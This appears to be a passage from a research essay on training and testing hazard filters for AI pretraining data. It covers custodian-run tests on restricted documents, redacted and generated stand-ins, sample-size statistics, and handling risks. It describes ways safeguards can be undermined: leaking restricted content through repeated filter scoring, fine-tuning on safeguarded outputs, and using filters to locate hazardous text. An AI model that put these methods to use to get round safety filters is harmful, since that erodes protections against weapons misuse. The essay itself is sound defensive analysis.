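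*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used seven existing models for tasks such as detecting nudity, estimating age and recognising poses. The researchers ran these models on 2,138 police-held images, 836 of them illegal, and trained a small final model to combine the outputs. That final model learned from real material, so the system isn't a pure example of training on stand-ins, and the researchers say the final model can't be distributed.

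The abstract reports a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, which is the average of the share of illegal images caught and the share of lawful images passed. This was the best validation score among all combinations of the seven models. On separate test images, the same combination scored 87.0%, with a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 82.9%. The test figures are better to quote, though the test set had only roughly 160 illegal images, so the true recall could be from 78% to 89%. A general-purpose image model used in place of the seven scored 86.1%, so the substitute tasks had no clear advantage in accuracy, but they did make the system's decisions easier to explain.

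A test on real material can still be too easy. The nudity model alone reached 90.5% on the validation images, although detecting nudity can't distinguish abuse imagery from adult pornography. Only 286 of the 1,302 lawful images were adult pornography, and many of the rest contained no people. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that this mix favours nudity detection. A weapons filter could get a similarly misleading high score if the custodian tested it on restricted protocols and office memos.

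### Training on the real images

The Polish public agency NASK-Dyżurnet receives reports of illegal content, and its authorised staff label the images. In *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) trained classifiers on this material without seeing the illegal images. They ran their programs remotely on an isolated server and received only combined results.

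Their task was to separate sexually explicit images from others, leaving age to another model. Training on the 7,688 fully labelled images gave an accuracy of 89.57%. Adding an earlier stage of training on ordinary photographs and adult pornography raised accuracy to 90.17%. Using only adult pornography in that stage lowered accuracy, possibly because it differs substantially from the agency's images. Similar subject matter therefore wasn't enough to make the extra training data useful, even for a classifier also trained on the real material.

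The Polish test was harder than the Brazilian one in an important way, because 44% of the images in its neutral class contained nudity or soft erotica. This makes the Polish system's 90% accuracy more impressive, though the two systems had different tasks.

Training on real material has drawbacks. Gutfeter and colleagues couldn't look at the illegal images that their models got wrong, so the errors were hard to diagnose. A trained model may also reveal information about its training data. Coelho and colleagues note that the British government forbids training on its national database of abuse images for this reason, even by the police. Testing a filter on real material poses less of this risk, because testing doesn't change the filter's parameters.

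### A child wearing glasses

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) used a stand-in to test what image generators can still produce after their training data is filtered. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training data that also includes adult sexual content, because a generator could otherwise combine the two subjects even if it had never seen an abuse image. The researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically test for that result, so they tested whether models trained on filtered data could produce a child wearing glasses.

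Glasses are a good substitute for the prohibited content because the rest of the problem stays the same. The filter still has to find real pictures of children, which researchers can lawfully collect and label, and the generator still has to combine two concepts it learned separately. Glasses may be easier or harder to combine with a child than the prohibited content would be, so the exact numbers may not apply to that content.

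The researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in images. The best found 93.9% of the images of children in one labelled sample but also flagged 35% of the other images. From a collection of 2.3 million images, it removed 27% and left an estimated 9,800 images of children.

They then trained generators on the filtered data, and human raters judged the results. Filtering made images of a child wearing glasses harder to generate, but users still needed at most 12 prompts to have a high chance of getting one. The children in these images also looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Further training on lawful pictures of children removed the protection, and the researchers showed that this can happen even if the original filter was perfect. The filtered models also became worse at generating harmless subjects such as playgrounds.

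The child-wearing-glasses test showed that the filter gave little protection despite its 94% recall. Testing only the filter would have missed this. Builders of text filters could use the same design by choosing a harmless skill that requires two kinds of knowledge, filtering out one of them, and testing whether the finished model can still perform the skill.

### A protocol for a custodian's test

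These cases suggest that developers of a hazard filter could combine the agency's expert labels with the Brazilian practice of running a finished model on real material.

The builder sends the custodian:

- the finished filter, with its threshold already fixed, in a form that runs offline on an ordinary computer
- the written definition of what it should flag
- some stand-in documents with their expected scores, so that the custodian can check that the filter is working properly

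The custodian chooses real documents without trying to match the stand-ins, because matching would reproduce the stand-ins' gaps. Two experts label each document independently. Documents should keep their original length, since harmless text around a dangerous passage can hide it from a classifier. For a conversation filter, the experts can write requests that draw on restricted knowledge and keep those requests inside the agency. The test of the nuclear classifier did not include this step.

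The custodian then reports how many documents of each broad type it tested and how many of those the filter caught. It does not share the texts, titles or individual scores. If its rules allow, it can add a general remark, for instance that most of the misses were short notes.

The builder can measure most false alarms without the custodian's help, because harmless text isn't secret. The exception is harmless text that resembles the restricted documents, such as unclassified reports from the same laboratories. The custodian should include some of these reports in the test, because otherwise a filter could score well by recognising a laboratory's house style.

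#### How many documents the test needs

The number of hazardous documents determines how precisely the test can measure recall. The table uses the usual 95% confidence level.

| Hazardous documents tested | If the filter catches all of them, true recall is at least | If it catches 90%, true recall is between |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 70% and 97% |
| 60 | 95% | 80% and 95% |
| 100 | 97% | 83% and 94% |
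| 300 | 99% | 86% and 93% |

Even 20 real documents would be worth testing if nothing better were available. A filter with 95% recall on stand-ins that caught only 8 of 20 real documents would clearly have failed to transfer. Smaller drops take more documents to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85%, the builder and custodian would need about 140 stand-ins and 140 real documents.

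The figures in the table assume that the documents are independent. Suppose the custodian has 300 documents, 10 from each of 30 projects. Documents from one project share vocabulary and layout, so the filter will tend to catch or miss them together. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of documents per project and *r* is the correlation between results within a project. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 documents give only about as much information as 55 independent ones. Removing near-duplicates, as Gutfeter and colleagues did, helps with the worst cases. Taking a few documents from many projects is also better than taking many from a few.

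Holders who want to report recall separately for each genre need enough documents in each. To show at least 95% recall on protocols, laboratory notes and correspondence, they would need about 60 of each, and the filter would have to catch them all.

The custodian may prefer to return only "pass" or "fail". If the standard is 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, a filter tested on 100 documents can miss no more than 4 to pass. A filter with a true recall of 95% would fail that test 56% of the time. With 300 documents, it can miss up to 21 and would fail only about 5% of the time.

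#### What repeated feedback reveals

Builders will want to fix a filter that fails and resubmit it. Each extra round of testing makes the score less trustworthy and reveals more about the restricted documents to the builder.

If a builder submits 20 versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 80%, and the custodian tests them all on the same 60 documents, the best version will probably score nearly 90% by luck alone. This calculation treats the versions' mistakes as unrelated. Real versions of one filter would make similar mistakes, which would reduce the inflation but not eliminate it. Ernesto and colleagues' score fell by five points from the images used to choose the combination to the test images.

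The score can also leak information. If a builder adds a single rule about some piece of equipment and the filter goes from catching 51 documents to catching 52, the builder learns that a restricted document probably mentions that equipment. A dishonest builder could submit a filter that flags only one word and learn from the score how many of the documents contain it. Corrected labels leak information in a similar way. If an agency kept changing "benign" to "concerning" for questions about one material, the builder could guess that the material mattered.

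A custodian can limit both problems by inspecting each filter before running it, rounding the counts and capping the number of rounds. It should also divide its documents into a development set, for feedback while the builder is changing the filter, and a final set that it uses once. A custodian with only 200 suitable documents might put 100 in each. If the builder changes the filter in response to the final result, the custodian will need new documents to test it again.

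## Whether stand-ins reduce the risk of handling dangerous material

Stand-ins usually lower the handling risk, but some steps of the work stay as dangerous as before, and generating text adds a new danger. Many builders use stand-ins to avoid starting a new collection of dangerous documents, which would add much more to the chance of a leak than a filter test run by a custodian. The test adds little because the custodian already holds the documents.

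### Where the risk arises

A filter builder collects material, reads and labels it, perhaps generates more, stores and shares it, and may release the trained filter. The table compares the steps of a project that uses stand-ins with those of one that uses real hazardous text.

| Step | Adjacent science | Redacted documents | Generated near-hazard text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Falls: the papers are already public | Remains: someone has to obtain the originals | Falls: the builder needs no originals |
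| Reading and labelling | Falls, though specialists may notice dangerous connections between papers | Remains: a person or program has to find every dangerous detail | Remains if experts check the text for accuracy |
| Generating | None, unless a model rewrites the papers | New if a model invents replacement details, because one of them might work | New: the model may write something dangerous that did not exist before |
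| Storing | Falls, but the selection would save an attacker some searching | Falls for the redacted copies, remains for any originals or removed passages | Depends on how accurate the text is |
| Sharing | Falls | Falls if readers can't guess the missing details | As for storing, though the builder can share the instructions instead of the text |
| Releasing the filter | Remains | Remains | Remains |

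Builders can also share material without meaning to. If they label documents with another company's hosted language model, they send that company every document. Running an open-weight model on their own computers avoids this. Publishing a filtered corpus can also reveal what the filter removed, because anyone who has the original corpus can compare the two.

The last row of the table is the same for all three kinds of stand-in because a filter that finds hazardous documents for deletion can also find them for an attacker who wants to read them. The attacker would set a higher threshold than a defender, since he needs only some of the documents and doesn't want to read through junk. A defender wants to catch nearly everything and can tolerate many false alarms. In the invented corpus of 400 million documents, the higher threshold missed half of the hazardous ones, but it would give an attacker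 the other 200,000, mixed with only about as many harmless ones.

Someone could use a hazard filter to find dangerous material. A filter that works better on real text is also better for this purpose, so training on stand-ins reduces this risk only if it makes the filter worse. The builder can limit the risk by keeping the filter private or by letting outsiders submit only a limited number of documents for scoring. Either choice makes the filter less useful to other developers, including those who release open-weight models, who arguably need it most.

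A released classifier may also reveal something about its training examples. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can sometimes tell whether a given text was in the training data, and that adding noise reduces this leak. Their experiments used conversations rather than weapons text.

### Public papers, restricted collections

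Adjacent science is arguably safe to handle because anyone can already read it. A builder who copies 20,000 published papers onto a server gives an attacker no new facts. Jaime Yassif, writing in 2026 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, argues that redacting biological data already in public is unlikely to work and could harm research and public health. Yassif would instead control access to the large datasets that laboratories have yet to produce.

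Holders of adjacent science collections are more cautious than this argument suggests they need to be. Researchers must register to download WMDP's flagged biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues worked only with existing stand-ins and released models that were weaker than other open models of the time, yet "in an abundance of caution" they withheld the documents their filters had removed. The documents removed in the first phase of training came from DCLM, a public collection of web text, so withholding them kept private only which texts the filters had selected.

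A selection of published material can be worth protecting because it saves people the work of finding the useful articles. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The programme never achieved its aim, but it shows that published science can help people with bad intentions, even when they have to find the useful articles themselves.

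Documents that are harmless individually can also be risky together as training data. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on outputs that pass another model's safeguards can raise the trained model's harmful capabilities.

The more useful a selection of documents would be to an attacker, the more protection it needs. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues withheld would probably be a poor guide, since they included text about a cancelled basketball tournament and a lot of ordinary medicine. The WMDP papers are a better guide because specialists chose their subjects. Registration won't stop a determined person, but it lets the holders record who asked for access and probably deters some casual users.

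Withholding a selection also prevents outsiders from counting the mistakes in it, and the random samples that O'Brien and colleagues printed are too few to give an error rate. A reasonable compromise would be to give vetted researchers a larger random sample and publish their findings.

### What the guidance recommends

Guidance written specifically for the training sets of hazard filters is hard to find. The closest industry document is Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025 about tests of what models know and can do in biology. It sorts information into three levels:

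| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | General methods, overall results, and an example question with hazardous details redacted |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other AI developers | Detailed methods, including datasets with hazardous knowledge |
| Only those who need it to manage the risk | Private datasets, and the training data used to improve a model's score on a biology test |

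If builders applied these levels to hazard filters, the public would see how a filter works and how it scored, but not its training set. That is stricter than necessary for adjacent science. The brief also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. Developers make that kind of claim when they use pretraining filters to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

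Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND propose a method for deciding case by case. Researchers score how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, each from 1 to 5. They combine the scores to decide whether to publish everything, publish without the methods and sensitive datasets, share the results only with selected people, or not do the research. They repeat the assessment as the project goes on. Repeating it would suit a builder who generates text, because nobody knows how accurate the text will be until the model has written it.

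One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very hard to control once researchers share it, even with a government and on a "need-to-know" basis. Sharing a dangerous training set with trusted partners is therefore much harder to reverse than sharing a finished filter's test scores.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) give an example of partial access in *BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions to test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer harmless ones. Organisations with a record in AI safety research can request the data. The researchers published their overall results but disguised the name of one dangerous subject, because most of the 52 models they tested answered every question about it. A set like this is easier to protect than a filter's training set, since it holds only a few hundred questions and no answers.

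Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous material from models' training data and having models refuse to discuss it with anyone except researchers who are checking that the removal worked. That exception leaves some handling risk, because the researchers can't check the removal without asking about the material.

### What the surrounding text gives away

Redaction protects a secret only if readers can't work out what is missing. When the toffee recipe has its ingredients, quantities and temperature masked, the oiled tray still suggests something sticky, and the warning about burns suggests that it is hot. If the builder forgot to mask the shopping list, the sugar is still on it. An experienced cook would recognize the recipe at once, and a language model could probably guess it, much as the model trained on hospital notes filled in a likely surname after "Dr.".

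A reader can use the equipment, the order of the steps, the safety advice and the references in a technical document to narrow down the masked details. The masks also reveal which details an expert thought worth hiding. A placeholder such as "TEMPERATURE" reveals more than a row of Xs, but it is more useful to the classifier.

Redacting a public document achieves very little, because anyone can search for a sentence the builder left intact and find the original. Redaction helps mainly with unpublished documents, which the builder first has to obtain. The safest arrangement is for a custodian to redact the documents and give the builder only the redacted versions.

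Someone has to check the redacted documents together as well as one by one, because one might reveal the quantities and another from the same project the ingredients. The custodian could ask a specialist who hasn't seen the originals to try to reconstruct the missing details, and cut more if the specialist succeeds. But each further cut also removes something the filter could have learned from. The custodian should also avoid keeping a file of the removed passages, which would be more dangerous than the originals because it would contain only the hazardous parts.

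A builder can reasonably publish one carefully redacted example, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Publishing thousands is much riskier, because readers can compare them, and one careless redaction may reveal what was removed from many of the others.

### Why better generated examples are more dangerous

Generated text avoids the problem of obtaining originals, but the closer an example comes to the hazard, the better it may train the filter and the more dangerous it is to make and keep. A vague paragraph about "mixing dangerous chemicals" is safe to store but teaches the classifier little about real protocols. A complete, accurate protocol might be an excellent training example, but writing one produces the kind of document the filter is supposed to catch.

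The conflict is less severe if the builder separates the features that make an example useful for training from those that make it dangerous. A filter for toffee recipes should flag a recipe whether it gives the temperature as 150 °C or, wrongly, as 120 °C, because both are attempts to make toffee. Untidy notes, abbreviations and missing steps could make the examples more realistic without making them more useful to an attacker.

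This works less well close to the boundary. To distinguish toffee from a warm drink of honey and milk, the filter has to learn which ingredients and temperatures matter, so at least some of the examples have to get them roughly right. Builders most need good examples of these close cases, which are also the hardest to write without accurate details.

Deshpande and colleagues found, in work on faulty chatbot answers, that more extreme examples aren't always better for training. It therefore seems sensible to start with mild examples and make them more realistic only if tests show that doing so improves the filter.

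#### The model that writes the examples

The helpful-only model that writes the examples can be more dangerous than the dataset, because a thief could ask it new questions. Sharma and colleagues could keep theirs under Anthropic's security. A developer that already keeps such a model for testing adds little risk by also using it to write examples, but a small research group would have to obtain and guard one for this purpose.

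Marshall and colleagues found that the least restrictive of the publicly available models they tested answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse for ordinary users. An attacker may therefore be able to get text much like the builder's training set without stealing anything, which would make a leak less serious. However, the researchers checked only whether the answers were substantive, not whether they were correct. If the builder uses a more capable model or has experts correct its output, the training set could be considerably more useful than anything an attacker can get from a public model.

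Generating the text may still cause legal trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who study how AI could assist weapons development may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. A builder should get legal advice before asking a model for weapons-relevant text, not only before storing it.

#### Do the model's mistakes make the text safe?

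Atanda and colleagues define an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information. Language models make mistakes, so a builder might argue that generated protocols aren't true, would fail if followed, and therefore aren't hazardous.

There is something to this argument. Technical procedures can be unforgiving, and one wrong step may ruin the result. But a model that makes mistakes does not make one in every document. Suppose a procedure depends on ten details and the model gets each of them right 70% of the time, independently. It would get all ten right in 2.8% of its attempts, so a training set of 10,000 examples would contain about 280 fully correct ones. (These figures are invented.)

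An attacker wouldn't know which 280 they were, but comparing examples could help. If 70% of generated toffee recipes give the right temperature, and the errors are independent, the majority of nine recipes will be right about 90% of the time. Models tend to repeat the same mistake, which makes comparison less reliable. Some mistakes matter little, and a reader with some training may notice and correct others.

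Experts have to read a particular set to tell how safe it is. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether automatic grading could replace expert readers. They had a language model introduce realistic mistakes into good technical answers, then graded the answers in two ways. Checking for a list of expected technical terms caught 10.5% of the mistakes, and having a language model compare each answer with reference answers caught only 50.9%.

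The checklist also gave misleading results for correct text. Kaunismaa and colleagues applied it to published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry, which contained about 40% of the expected terms. Answers from a weaker model contained about the same share, and answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82%. The expected terms came from a strong model's writing, so the checklist evidently measured how much a text resembled such writing. A builder who used it to confirm that generated text was inaccurate could easily mistake accurate text for inaccurate text, or the reverse.

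Marshall and colleagues face the same problem with models' answers. They point out that a slightly incorrect answer to a dangerous question differs from an accurate one, but their benchmark can't yet distinguish the two.

Expert review brings back a risk that generated text was meant to avoid. Reviewers have to know the correct procedure, so if they mark the mistakes, a reader could use their notes to fix the text. It would be safer for them to report only whether each example is acceptable and to delete the ones that aren't. A builder could also delete the whole set after training and keep the instructions that produced it. This gives someone less time to steal the text, but the builder then has to generate new text to investigate the filter's errors or retrain it.

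### Who bears the risk

Apart from the risks of building it, a filter that misses real hazardous text puts the public at risk. In the invented corpus, a fall in recall from 95% to 70% left another 100,000 hazardous documents in the training data. A builder who never handles a dangerous document could therefore still create more risk overall than one who carefully handles a few hundred.

Builders have reason to prefer this outcome even when it is worse overall. Investigators might trace a leaked collection to the company that made it, which would then take the blame, but hardly anyone could trace an attack to a web page that a filter missed years earlier. Outsiders can't easily correct for this by judging the filters. According to GovAI's June 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards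 against biological misuse are effective.

#### A guarded real set compared with stand-ins alone

Suppose two teams are building a filter for the same language model. One uses published papers and generated text. The other uses the same material plus 300 real hazardous documents, which it keeps in a guarded facility and uses for training and testing.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what the facility would involve. It divides pathogen data into five levels, the lowest of which covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. For the two highest, it recommends trusted research environments, which health researchers already use for patient records. Approved researchers run their programs on isolated computers that hold the data, and take away only results that someone has checked. The operators record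 who uses the data and how. The proposal is meant for new laboratory data, but the same arrangement could hold a small set of documents.

| | Stand-ins plus a guarded real set | Stand-ins only |
|---|---|---|
| Worst leak | Labelled documents that experts have confirmed are dangerous | A selection of public papers, and generated text of uncertain accuracy |
| Chance of a leak | Lower, if few people have access and the controls work | Probably higher, because the team is likely to guard the material less strictly |
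| Knowledge of recall on real text | A rough estimate, if the team keeps some documents for testing | Very little, unless a custodian tests the filter |
| Likely blind spots | Kinds of hazard missing from both the 300 documents and the stand-ins | Anything that differs too much from the stand-ins |
| Cost and delay | High | Low to moderate |
| Use of the finished filter | May have to stay inside the facility | Fewer restrictions |

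The last row could be a serious obstacle. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers to export the parameters of a model trained on high-hazard content, and a filter trained on the 300 documents is such a model. The team would have to filter the whole corpus inside the facility and couldn't use the filter to screen conversations elsewhere. It could avoid this by training only on stand-ins and using the real documents to set the threshold and test the result. The filter would then miss whatever it might have learned from 300 more examples, which could be a small loss.

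The facility would also be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the US Congress fund a shared one so that small laboratories can take part. Access could be slow, since committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. A small team with a limited budget might do more good spending the money on better stand-ins and a custodian's test.

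The guarded project is safer if the harm it prevents by catching more hazardous text exceeds the extra expected harm from a leak. The scoring method Atanda and colleagues propose is too coarse to settle this. They note that it can put chances of 0.01% and 1% in the same category, although the expected harm is 100 times as large at 1%. The answer depends on several facts the teams could investigate.

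The most important measurement is how far recall falls between stand-ins and real text. If a custodian's test shows that the filter trained on stand-ins catches 95% of stand-ins and 94% of real documents, training on the guarded set can improve recall very little. If the filter catches 60% of the real documents, the case for using the guarded set is much stronger, provided that using it raises that figure. The team could check this by training one filter with some of the real documents and another without them, then testing both on the rest. If the two filters did about equally well, the team should stop using the real documents for training.

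The harm from a leak also depends on how much the 300 documents would add to what an attacker can already find. If all of them are on the open web, a leak would mainly save the attacker the work of searching and checking. If they include unpublished methods, the harm could be far greater, and a custodian should probably keep them.

The harm from a missed document depends on the language model. Better recall matters more to the developer of an open-weight model, who can't block dangerous conversations after release. If the model can't learn a dangerous method from one or two leftover documents, a modest improvement in recall may not justify creating a new collection of dangerous text.
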